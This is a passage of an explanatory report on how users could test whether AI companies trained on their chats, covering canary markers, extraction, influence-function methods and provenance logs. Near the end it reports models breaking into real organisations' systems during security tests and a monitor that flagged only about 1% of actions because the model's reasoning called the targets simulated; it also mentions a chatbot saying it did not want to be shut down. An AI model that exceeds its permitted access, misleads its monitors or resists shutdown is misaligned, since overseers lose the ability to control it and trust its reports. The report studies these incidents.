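The 10% error rate came from models that the team had trained without the documents, so the objection to ordinary membership tests also applies to the marker. An auditor could avoid this problem by drawing the marker string at random and ranking it against unused strings.

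No published study appears to have planted markers in real chatbot accounts to test whether a company respects an opt-out. Auditors could set up several hundred accounts that hold realistic conversations, allowing training in half and switching it off in the rest. They would draw separate canaries for the two groups, repeat each across many accounts, and wait for the next model. If canaries from the opted-out accounts ranked highly, that would be evidence of a violation. If only the other group's canaries ranked highly, the opt-out probably worked. If neither group's did, the result would be inconclusive, because the test would also have failed to detect chats that the company was free to use.

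Such a study would need token probabilities for strings that the auditors choose. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Google's APIs offer some access to these probabilities, but the access varies between models and could disappear. The auditors would also have to keep their accounts secret, since a company that recognised the accounts could treat them differently.

### Word-for-word reproduction

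Extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce training text word for word, does not need a marker. A claimant who gives a model the first line of an unpublished draft and receives the next three sentences exactly has strong evidence that the draft was in the training set. Zhang and colleagues explain why with a rough formula:

false positive rate ≈ number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible continuations

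Suppose a passage is 50 tokens long, about two or three sentences, and the writer had only two reasonable choices at each token. That gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible passages. Even after a million prompts, a model would have around a one in a billion chance of producing the right one by luck.

The formula assumes that all the continuations are about equally likely, which Zhang and colleagues call a simplification. This assumption fails for standard text. A model that has learned ordinary mathematics may complete a textbook definition, or the usual opening of a proof by induction, without having seen the claimant's version. A model can also copy text that the tester supplied in the prompt.

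As with membership tests, the claimant should use only text they wrote themselves, not the chatbot's replies, and should exclude anything that also appears in a preprint, shared document or co-author's account. If the text meets these conditions, a long exact match is probably the clearest evidence a user can get without the company's help.

When *The New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, a key piece of evidence was that ChatGPT could reproduce long passages from the newspaper's articles. But Wei, Wang and Jia point out that many copies of a large newspaper's articles may exist across the internet, and that most training text cannot be recovered exactly.

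Books show the same pattern. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost completely, but that most models had not memorised most of the books they tested. In 2026, Ahmed and colleagues extracted about 96% of the same novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%. These experiments show that a commercial model can memorise and reproduce long texts, but the novel is one of the most widely copied books in the world.

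An unpublished chat is at the other extreme. Banaei and colleagues measured a 2.2% rise in probability per token after a single exposure, which would make an exact 50-token passage only about three times as likely. If the model gave a typical token a probability of 5% beforehand, the passage started with a probability of roughly 10⁻⁶⁵. So a company could train on the mathematician's draft once and nobody would ever see the model reproduce it.

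### Why silence proves so little

A company can remove both kinds of evidence without meaning to hide anything. A privacy filter may remove a random string because it looks like a password or an account number. Deduplication, which removes repeated text from a training set, may delete the copies that a canary depends on. Meeus and colleagues expected their passages to survive the usual kind of deduplication, which compares whole documents, but not a search for repeated passages. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different versions of a passage to keep such a search from finding them.

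A random string will probably disappear if the company summarises chats or uses them to generate synthetic examples. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that the more surprising a canary is, the less it influences synthetic text made from the data that contains it. In direct training, by contrast, surprising strings are easier to detect. A claimant who doesn't know which method the company uses therefore cannot choose the best marker, and may need to plant several kinds.

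The idea itself can pass through all these steps. A program could restate the mathematician's lemma in different notation, without reusing any sentence from the chat, and a model trained on the result could still learn how to use the lemma. Canary and extraction tests would then find nothing.

A model may also have learned text that it does not repeat. King and colleagues note that Anthropic trains its models not to disclose personal data from the training set, even if a user asks for it. A company can also filter the model's output to block long copied passages. In either case, the training set may still contain the text even though the chatbot does not reproduce it.

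Suppose that, before any test, there is a 50% chance that a company trained on a user's chats, and that a marker would reveal such training 20% of the time. A negative result lowers the chance only to about 44%, so the company could not clear itself by showing that its model failed to recognise a canary or complete a draft.

Markers also help only people who planted them in advance. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Thom, Buckmaster or Mestre did so. They could still use the method that Rossi and colleagues developed, which is to look for hashes or other random strings that were already in their chats. They could also test whether a model can continue their unpublished drafts.

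A canary can be useful even if it leaves no measurable trace in the model. De-identification may prevent a company from finding a user's chats by name, but an exact string is easy to search for. A court or regulator with access to the training set could use the string to find the chat that contained it, provided the company had kept the original wording.

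## Calculating the influence of training data from inside the company

Finding a claimant's chats in the training set proves that they were included, but not that the model would have been different without them. The company could measure the chats' influence by retraining the model without them, or estimate it with a formula. Estimating how much particular training data contributed to a model's output is called training data attribution.

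### Training again without the chats

Ideally, the company would repeat all of the training without the chats or anything derived from them, then count how often the old and new models each produce the disputed idea. This is expensive. Each of Speck and Shepard's training runs took 9.8 hours, even though their models were tiny by today's standards. A company could save money by starting from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) made just before it first used any of the chats. If it used them only in fine-tuning, it would not have to repeat pre-training.

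Chance makes the result harder to interpret, because training usually starts from random weights and uses the texts in random order. Suppose removing the chats lowers a model's score on some test problems by one standard deviation of the scores from repeated runs. The company would need to train about 17 models with the chats and 17 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the effect were half as large, it would need 64 of each.

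The company could instead retrain the model with the same starting weights and the same order of texts. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) separates the question of how models trained without the data would behave on average from the question of how one specific model would have behaved if only the data had been different. Once the random choices are fixed, the company can answer the second question exactly by retraining once. The second question seems to be the right one, because a claimant's complaint is about one released model.

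But even an exact answer can mislead, because almost any change to the data slightly alters the course of training, which might change some answers for reasons unrelated to the text's content. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, which also fixed the random choices, even random characters shifted the final weights about as far as a real passage did. The company should therefore also remove the chats of several other users, one user at a time, and check whether removing the claimant's chats changes the disputed answers more.

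### A formula in place of retraining

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. The idea comes from statistics, where Hampel described it in 1974, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

Suppose a company has n training examples and chooses the model's weights, θ, to minimise the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

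L(z, θ) is the loss on example z when the model has weights θ. The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. At the minimum, every entry in the gradient of the average loss is zero, since otherwise a small change to the weights would reduce that loss.

Now give one example, z, a little extra weight, ε. Training then minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the minimum moves to new weights, θ′, where the slopes again add up to zero:

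∇J(θ′) + ε∇L(z, θ′) = 0

Close to the old minimum, the slopes of J grow in proportion to the distance from it, so ∇J(θ′) ≈ H(θ′ − θ). H is the Hessian, a table of how much each slope changes as each weight changes. In other words, it describes how sharply the average loss curves. Substituting this into the equation and solving it gives

θ′ − θ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the original average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. To find the effect on some measured quantity f, such as the log-probability of a certain answer, multiply the shift in the weights by the slopes of f:

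change in f when z is removed ≈ (1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The result is large when the weights that affect the loss on z also affect f and the other examples do little to constrain those weights.

A simple example is a model with a single weight θ, fitted to the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with a loss of ½(θ − z)² on each number z. The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 5. There, the slope of the loss on the number 8 is 5 − 8 = −3, and the curvature H is 1. The measured quantity is θ itself, so ∇f is 1. The formula predicts that dropping the 8 will change the mean by ¼ × 1 × 1 × (−3) = −0.75.

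The real change is −1, because 2, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4. The formula underestimates the change because it still gives each remaining number a weight of a quarter, when each is now a third of the data. This error shrinks as the data grows, and with a million numbers it would be about one part in a million.

### From four numbers to billions of weights

The loss in this example has a single minimum that is easy to find, but a language model's loss has many, and companies usually stop training before they reach one. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore use the formula to estimate, roughly, how the finished model would change if the company gave a training example slightly more weight while keeping the model's parameters and its other answers close to what they are now. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026)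 likewise warns against reading the result as a direct prediction of what retraining would produce. An early chat might affect what a model can learn later, and a calculation that starts from the finished model could miss that.

The other difficulty is the size of the Hessian. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied models with up to 52 billion weights, and the full Hessian of the largest would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They therefore used an approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers of the network. It replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables, one describing the signals entering the layer and the other describing the slopes of the loss at its output. It then corrects the estimate of how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

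The team still had to calculate a gradient for every training passage they considered. For most of their analysis, they searched at least 10 million passages, only part of the pre-training data, and shared the computation among dozens of queries. They checked EK-FAC's estimates against answers to the narrower question, not against the results of retraining.

Grosse and colleagues found that no single passage had much effect on the answers they studied. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the eight cases they plotted for the largest model, no passage reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to an 11% increase in that probability. They concluded that the model had learned to give these answers from many examples together.

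They also found that influence becomes more abstract as models grow. When a chatbot said it did not want to be shut down, the most influential passages for a model with 810 million weights merely shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passages included a scene from a novel in which a computer is lonely and a story about a man dying of thirst. A chat that affected a large model's proof might therefore look very different from the proof.

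TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, saves computing time by using random numbers to compress each gradient into a short list of numbers. Similar gradients usually stay similar after compression. TRAK then averages the results over several trained models.

To test whether such methods predict retraining, researchers remove a random share of the training data, retrain the model, and record the new loss on a test question. They repeat this many times and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A correlation of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, TRAK and EK-FAC often scored below 0.4. On Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, they did no better than guessing. Their predictions were also of the wrong order of magnitude, which matters to a claimant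 who wants to know how large an effect was.

### Following the training run step by step

Training is a long series of small updates, each depending on the one before. In principle, someone with a full record of training can work backwards from the finished model through every update, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each example contributed. This method, called unrolled differentiation, works even if the model hasn't reached a minimum, and it doesn't require inverting H.

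Working through every training update takes a lot of computation, so Bae and colleagues proposed an approximation called SOURCE in 2024. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, does the calculation exactly. It saves some of the intermediate states and recomputes the rest as needed.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, tested four methods' predictions against real retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on encyclopedia articles, retrained it 400 times with some of the data removed, and used each method to predict the loss on 50 test passages. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar, another method based on compressed gradients, 0.18. By the usual measure, EK-FAC's predictions explained only about 9% of the variation in the results. The comparison favours MAGIC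 because MAGIC retraces the exact training run, while EK-FAC and TrackStar use only a single checkpoint. But a company investigating its own released model could also have the information needed to retrace the run.

MAGIC takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model, and the calculation has to be repeated for each output of interest. For a single claimant, retraining the model once without their chats would take less compute, and the company could then test the new model on any prompt. MAGIC makes more sense when many claimants dispute the same output, because one calculation scores every training example.

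In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed to study many outputs. One pass through training can measure a weighted mixture of several outputs, so a few well-chosen mixtures give approximate scores for all of them. The method outperformed other computationally feasible approaches on a 92-million-weight language model trained on simple stories.

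All these successes involved fine-tuning or fairly short training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried MAGIC on models with 86 million and 152 million weights that they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 updates, some numbers in the calculation grew so large that 45% of the scores overflowed. When the team limited this growth, the scores' agreement with retraining was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, which could easily be chance.

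The method worked much better over short periods of training. Across four windows of 100 updates in the larger model's training, agreement was between 0.86 and 0.99. In a 400-update window for the smaller model, it was −0.08, though that test also used fewer texts in each update. A company could probably use MAGIC to study a brief fine-tuning stage, but could not yet rely on it for all of pre-training.

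| Method | Largest language model in these tests | Main cost | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 52 billion weights | A gradient for every passage searched | 0.26 on GPT-2; about chance on Gemma-2B |
| TRAK | About 2 billion | Gradients from several trained models | Often below 0.4; about chance on Gemma-2B |
| SOURCE | GPT-2, about 125 million | Curvature estimates at several checkpoints | 0.39 |
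| MAGIC, fine-tuning | 7 billion, training only a small add-on | Three to five trainings for each output | 0.98 on GPT-2; 0.97 on Gemma-2B |
| MAGIC, full pre-training run | 86 million | As above | About chance |

Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a model with 7 billion weights to score each token in the fine-tuning data for its effect on the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores raised the test loss by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. The high-scoring tokens therefore mattered as a group, but the test did not measure the accuracy of individual scores or include the usual comparison with many retrained models.

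Lee and colleagues also found that the scores of individual blocks of text did not carry over from one training run to another. When they changed the random seed, the number of texts in each update or the training algorithm, the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. Patterns for whole categories of text, such as worked examples, did carry over. A high score for one chat may therefore be partly a coincidence of the run that produced the released model.

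Averaging over many training runs would remove chance differences between them but could hide a real effect. Suppose every model trained without a claimant's chats produces the disputed idea in 2 of 1,000 answers. Of the models trained with the chats, one in five produces it in 10 of 1,000 answers and the rest never do. The average is 2 in 1,000 either way, so comparing only averages would show no influence.

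In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) estimate how removing an example changes the range of models that training might produce. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point hardly moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between training runs. They confirmed a similar effect by retraining models that recognise handwritten digits. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation if training lasts long enough, even when the loss has no single minimum. Their demonstrations were tiny compared with a chatbot, so the work offers a better way to frame the question but not a tool that a company could use today.

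### Failures to find the responsible data

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a test that should have been easy. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-weight models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on 230 harmless examples and 20 harmful ones. When a model gave a harmful answer, they checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was one of the 20 harmful ones.

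Three versions of the influence calculation got this right between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time for Llama 2, and between 10% and 21% for Mistral. A random choice would have been right 8% of the time. The harmful examples clearly mattered, because Llama 2 complied with 90% of harmful requests after training on the mixture but only 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone. A much simpler method, which compared the model's internal representations of the texts, was right at least 96% of the time. But it measures similarity, so it would also give a high score to a similar example that had no effect.

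Li and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failure: errors in approximating H⁻¹, fine-tuning that may not have reached a minimum, and a mismatch between changes in a model's weights and changes in its behaviour. Later work has reduced the first two problems. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) addresses the calculation with H⁻¹ and describes averaging scores over several trained models. MAGIC avoids both. Li and colleagues did not test MAGIC or EK-FAC.

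The third objection is only partly right. The weights can move without much effect on behaviour. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, a single text moved them a long way, but the measured difference in behaviour reached only 3% of that between two models with different random starts. The influence formula multiplies the change in the weights by ∇f, so movements that do not affect the measured quantity add nothing to the result. The result is still misleading if f is a poor measure of the behaviour in dispute. Accuracy also remains a problem. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

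A controlled test of factual knowledge more directly addresses where an idea came from. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences most likely to teach certain facts. For example, to remove the fact that Paris is the capital of France, they removed every sentence that mentioned both Paris and France. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two.

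Accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points, from 20.5%, so the second model must have learned or guessed many of the facts from other text. For each of the 261 facts that only the first model knew, the team then looked at the ten sentences that an EK-FAC-like method rated most influential. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both names, and 66% mentioned just one. Some of them may have helped, but if a company used such scores to decide whose chats had taught its model a lemma, it might credit people who had only mentioned the same mathematical objects. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such mistakes could lead to unfair payment or blame.

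### From one example to a whole account

A claimant usually wants to know the effect of a whole account, and the standard way to estimate it is to add up the scores of its chats. The formula's error grows with the share of the data removed. Dropping 6 and 8 from the earlier example lowers the mean from 5 to 3, but their scores add up to a fall of only 1. But one user's chats are such a tiny share of a chatbot's training set that this particular error would be negligible.

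Overlap between chats is a bigger problem. Suppose a mathematician explains the same lemma in four chats, each of which halves the model's remaining chance of failing a certain problem. With all four, the model solves it 94% of the time, and removing any one lowers this to 88%. The four separate effects add up to about 25 percentage points, but removing all four chats would lower the success rate by 94 points. Adding separate effects can also overstate the total. If the model needs one chat for the lemma and another for the trick that makes it useful, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, so the sum counts it twice.

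Tests that remove random texts rarely reveal this problem, because most of those texts are unrelated to each other. A company that wants to rely on the scores should check them by removing whole accounts from the training data and retraining the model.

Public literature can overlap with a chat in the same way. If a colleague's lecture notes contain the mathematician's argument, the model may be able to learn it from either the notes or the chats alone. Each source then has a counterfactual influence of zero, although removing both might make the model fail. Published papers could have made Thom's chats redundant.

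Another measure, the Shapley value, would divide the credit among the sources. It averages how much a source adds over every order in which the company could have added the sources. If the chats and the notes are equally useful and either is enough, each gets half. The Shapley value doesn't measure what would have happened without the chats, so a company could truthfully report zero influence while a claimant reasonably felt entitled to half the credit. Calculating it exactly for n sources would take 2ⁿ training runs, which is more than a billion for 30 sources.

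Chatbots also go through several stages of training, and an early stage can affect what a model learns later. Lee and colleagues gave two models the same 800 updates of arithmetic training. The model first trained on computer code then solved 130 of 200 new problems, compared with 26 for the model first trained on web text. A calculation that covered only the arithmetic stage would miss the code's influence. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends EK-FAC across stages but still has to approximate H.

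Influence is even harder to calculate for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and then trains on the scores they receive. Without a claimant's ratings, the reward model would score some answers differently, so the chatbot would change slightly, write different answers, and train on those instead. A calculation based on the original answers cannot fully account for this difference.

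The calculation can miss a chat that was used only to create other training data. If the company trained on a synthetic exercise based on the chat, but not on the chat itself, the calculation would score only the exercise. The company would have to identify everything it had made from the account's chats, which depends on its provenance logs. If an earlier model had learned from the chat and then written training text for the disputed model, the company would need to calculate the chat's influence on the earlier model and the influence of the earlier model's text on the disputed one. Any errors in the first calculation would carry over to the second.

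### What a score would mean for one mathematical idea

The company first has to choose which output to measure. The simplest choice is the log-probability of the proof exactly as the model wrote it. But another proof could use the same idea in different words, and a chat might raise the probability of this one just by using the same notation. Lee and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity because their worked examples had the same format as the test questions, so the influence scores reflected both arithmetic and formatting.

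One remedy is to subtract a sentence's influence on a wrong statement from its influence on a nearly identical correct one, as Sindlinger and colleagues did. A mathematician could write two versions of the key step in the same style, with a small change that makes one false. Most of the effect of notation and style would then cancel out. The difference might still reflect general mathematical skill, so the company should also test other lemmas from the same field.

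Another approach measures how often the model uses the idea, regardless of wording. The company has the model attempt the problem many times, and experts who haven't heard the claimant's account mark which attempts contain the idea. Those marks can serve as rewards in a formula that gives a gradient for the behaviour as a whole. Quirke and colleagues built this method into their software for behaviours that a judge can recognise but nobody can specify in advance. Researchers have used it to find the fine-tuning data behind a model's broadly harmful behaviour, and filtering out that data reduced the behaviour.

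Suppose the measured quantity is the natural logarithm of the rate at which the idea appears. If the account's total influence is s, then removing the account multiplies the rate by about e⁻ˢ. The table shows the effect on a model that currently produces the idea in 10 of every 1,000 answers.

| Influence of the account (s) | Rate without the chats | Answers out of ten that would be missing |
|---|---|---|
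| 0.1 | 9 in 1,000 | About 1 |
| 0.69 | 5 in 1,000 | 5 |
| 2.3 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 |

A score above 0.69 would mean that at least half of the answers containing the idea would not have appeared without the chats. If a court accepted the calculation, such a score would roughly match the civil standard of more likely than not. Few passages in Grosse and colleagues' study had an influence above 0.1, but many chats about one lemma from a single account could plausibly add up to 0.69.

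Such a threshold is useful only if the size of the score is right. EK-FAC and TRAK could not be used for this, because their predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests. MAGIC might be usable if the company had used the chats in a short fine-tuning stage and had checked some predictions by retraining. For pre-training, the company would still have to train the model again.

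Either side could also cheat by choosing a method that favors it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick the method that supports their claim, even after other methods have failed to support it. A company could do the same to make a claimant's influence look small. To prevent this, both sides should agree on the method, the output and the comparison accounts before anyone calculates a score.

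### Matching text is not measuring influence

Some tools search the training data for text that resembles a model's answer. The Allen Institute for AI released one such tool, OLMoTrace, in 2025 for its open OLMo models. It highlights parts of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds and needs no gradients. Lee and colleagues call such text matching corroborative, as opposed to contributive methods, which estimate what would have happened without the data.

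A match shows that the words were in the training set, but the model might have produced them without training on the matching document, because they may also appear in many other documents or be easy to predict. Training text can also influence an answer without matching it, especially in large models. In Grosse and colleagues' study, the most influential passages for these models often shared only a theme with the answer.

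A search can still be very useful to a claimant. If an unusual step in the proof matched a sentence in the claimant's chats and nothing else in the training set, that would be strong evidence of inclusion and a good reason to pay for a retraining experiment. OLMoTrace can search OLMo's training data because that data is public. Only the companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could search their own training data this way, or let someone else do it.

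### Who could run the calculation

Calculating influence requires much more than access to a chatbot. Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, and estimating H also requires a large sample of the training data. MAGIC and SOURCE also need checkpoints from the training run, and MAGIC needs the exact order of the texts and the training algorithm's settings. Even when a company publishes a model's final weights, as Meta has done with Llama, outsiders who lack the earlier checkpoints can use these two methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

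A claimant cannot calculate how much their chats influenced GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude by asking the model questions. The calculation requires the weights and the training data, so in practice only the company or an expert working with its data could do it.

Even an expert inside the company could not use an influence score to prove that a user's chats were in the training set. The formula estimates how the model would change if a given text had more or less weight in training, so it produces a score for any text, including one the company never used. The expert must first establish from the company's records that the chats were in the training set.

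## What a company's own records can show

If a company kept a provenance log, it could use it to check whether a claimant's chats were in the training set. In a complete log, every chat, file and model has its own number, and every entry links something the company made to the material that went into it. An expert could follow the entries forward from an account to each model trained on its chats, or back from a model to the accounts whose chats were used to train it.

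### What the log needs to contain

The log would begin with the account's training settings, of which there may be several, on the date of each chat. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, voice mode has a separate control. Codex has its own setting for extra material from a user's coding environment, and changing the ChatGPT setting does not affect it. Buckmaster put his drafts into Codex, so OpenAI would need the history of both the ChatGPT and Codex settings.

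OpenAI may also train on Trusted Access sessions, which allow sensitive work in areas such as cybersecurity, even if the user has switched training off. When someone uses ChatGPT without signing in, the browser stores their training setting, so the company may have no account history to check. OpenAI lets people who have deleted an account open another with the same email address after 30 days, so a search by email could find the wrong account.

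The log would then list each snapshot (a fixed copy of all the eligible chats on one date) that included the chat, and what each filter removed. It would also list everything the company made from the chat, the training runs that used each file, and the run that produced the released model. A model's name is not precise enough to identify that last run. During the Navier–Stokes effort, for example, OpenAI moved its agents to a further trained version of the same model, which might have learned from data that was not used to train the earlier version.

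### Following one chat

Suppose the mathematician describes an unpublished lemma to a chatbot on 3 March, and one of the company's models uses the lemma in a proof in December. The table follows the chat through the company's systems.

| Date | What happens | What still connects the mathematician to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The company stores the chat, with training on | Account number |
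| 10 March | The company copies the chat into a snapshot | Account number |
| 11 March | A filter masks a colleague's name but leaves the lemma | Account number |
| 12 March | The company replaces the account number with a random one and keeps no list matching the two | The chat's wording |
| 25 March | A contractor compares two replies in the chat, and the company trains a reward model on this and 400,000 other comparisons | The chat's wording, in the comparison file |
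| 8 April | A model writes 40 exercises based on this chat and 49 others | The lemma, if an exercise uses it |
| 20 April | The company trains Model A with the chat, the exercises and the reward model | The wording of the training files |
| 30 June | The mathematician exports the chat and deletes it from the account | The wording of the de-identified copies |
| 1 September | The company deletes the snapshot and the training files | The exported copy, if the log kept a fingerprint to compare it with |
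| 15 October | Model A writes practice proofs, and the company trains Model B on them | Nothing specific to the mathematician |

The company first loses track of the chat on 12 March, when it cuts the link to the account. It can still search for the chat's wording, but the filter has already changed some of it. OpenAI has released a version of its Privacy Filter that runs on a user's own computer. A claimant could run the exported chat through it to get a rough idea of what text would have survived, then suggest search terms from that text. According to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, OpenAI itself uses a fine-tuned version and warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers.

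Anthropic may be able to trace more than this. It stores de-identified chats in its training pipelines but promises that a chat the user deletes "will not be used for future model training". To keep that promise for chats already in the pipeline, it would need a way to match a deleted chat to its de-identified copy. If it has one, it could use the same method to check for a claimant's chats.

After 1 September, a search of the invented company's files would find nothing, even though Model A had trained on the chat. Real companies' retention periods vary. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. OpenAI sets no fixed period for training data in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, but periodically reviews whether it still needs the data. When Anthropic decides how long to keep personal data, it considers how long it needs the data to "investigate, reproduce or explain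 a model's behavior", which seems to cover a dispute over a model's proof.

A company can still have a log of a chat after the text is deleted. If it had recorded a hash of the original chat, an expert could hash the exported copy and check whether the two hashes matched. This works only if the copies are identical, because changing one character changes the whole hash. The company would therefore need to record the hash before filtering the chat and link it to the filtered version.

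Ratings raise a different problem. The contractor who compared the replies probably did not know whose chat it was. Cox reported that hundreds of contractors review ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI without seeing usernames. The log could still show that the comparison was used to train the reward model. But every score from that model depends slightly on all the comparisons, so the log would link each score equally to everyone whose chat was in the file.

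For the exercises, the log could list the 50 chats given to the model, but not which of them led to a particular exercise. An expert could read all 40 exercises to look for the lemma. A search for the original wording might fail, because OpenAI's synthetic data includes multilingual examples, so a lemma explained in German could reappear in Japanese.

The entry for 15 October is accurate but almost useless as evidence. If Model A trained on the chats of 10 million people, everything it writes derives from all their chats, and so does Model B. A company that counted this as derived data would have to tell all 10 million that their data was included. Reporting separately on material made directly from a claimant's chats and on text from a model trained on those chats would be more informative.

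### What companies and open projects already record

Open projects already publish the part of the log that covers files and training runs, so keeping it is clearly feasible. For its OLMo models, the Allen Institute for AI has released the training data, intermediate checkpoints and the order of the texts, so outsiders can look up which texts a model was trained on in a given update. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, publishes its experiments as they run. Its software identifies each dataset and model by the settings and earlier steps that produced it. However, these projects train mainly on public text, so they have not had to trace data from millions of private accounts through de-identification.

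Large companies have found it difficult to trace personal data even when no AI training is involved. In 2021, privacy engineers at Facebook wrote in an internal document that they could not confidently promise to keep certain data out of certain uses, because they had too little control over how their systems used data. Motherboard published the document in 2022, and Facebook replied that the document did not describe all of the company's controls. In 2025, engineers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, described a system that traces data by analysing code and comparing the inputs and outputs of running programs. A system like this can show that chats flow into a training file, but to answer a claimant the company would also need to trace individual chats.

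AI companies keep detailed records of their own training runs. In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The company reviewed training episodes from five models. It also established that it had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with certain safety exercises and one without, and had released the one without. It then trained another version from an earlier checkpoint to see whether more of these exercises would have helped.

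Even with all of these records, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the model's biased reasoning about whether its targets were real. A company might also disclose less about a user's chats than Anthropic did about these exercises, which were its own material.

Some standards and tools cover parts of the problem. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standards in 2024 for describing a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. They apply to whole datasets, but a claimant needs the same information about individual chats. The Open Source Security Foundation released a tool in 2025 for signing models that lets anyone check whether a model's files have changed since the company signed them. If a company signed both the released model and the record of the training run that produced it, an expert could confirm that the record belonged to that model.

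### Searching for one user

Anthropic's investigation also shows how many records a company can search. It began on 23 July with 141,006 test runs, and staff identified three incidents the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). They later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed.

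If the average transcript had 20,000 tokens and Claude could read a million tokens for $1, the review would have cost about $184,000. The transcript length and the price are assumptions, and longer transcripts or a more expensive model could raise the cost several times over. It would still be small for OpenAI, which spent millions of dollars on one mathematical problem.

The transcripts came from tests and training, not from customers' chats, which could be far more numerous. According to Cox, ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If each had 50 stored chats of 5,000 characters, there would be 45 billion chats, or about 225 terabytes of text. A hundred computers that each read a gigabyte per second could search all of it for an exact phrase in under 40 minutes. If the phrase turned up in 100,000 chats, an AI model could review them for about $125 at the same price per token.

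Searching for an idea that has no distinctive phrase is much more expensive. An AI model reading all 45 billion chats would process about 56 trillion tokens, which would cost $56 million. But a company would only need to search the chats it had selected for training, and sorting them by subject first could greatly reduce the cost. Computing costs are unlikely to prevent a search for one user. Staff would probably spend more time finding every copy of the user's chats and working out which models had used them than running the search.

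Anthropic's first search also failed to find every copy. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access, and one of those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Staff found the missing set only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A company looking for a claimant's conversations could make a similar mistake by searching its main chat archive but overlooking a contractor's rating files. OpenAI may also train on conversations with its support service if the user's training setting is on, and these might be stored in yet another place.

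The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a method that misses 40% of incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time. Anthropic also already knew about these four and may have designed the search with them in mind. A company searching for a claimant's lemma could test its method properly by adding 300 reworded chats about other lemmas to a copy of its files. If the search found all 300, it would probably miss fewer than 1% of chats reworded in the same way.

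The text under review can also mislead an AI reviewer. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the targets as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Similarly, if the chatbot called a new lemma "standard" in a claimant's chat, an AI reviewer might accept that description and overlook the chat. Reviewers should therefore see the mathematics without the chatbot's comments on it.

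### Three answers a company could give

The simplest answer a company can give is that the account was excluded. To support it, the company needs the history of the account's settings and evidence that the selection program applied them. It does not need to find the claimant's de-identified chats, because it would have left them out before removing the account numbers. It must still check the exceptions, such as rated answers, flagged chats and Trusted Access sessions. It must also check co-authors' accounts, since Thom discussed his work with a colleague who may have had different settings.

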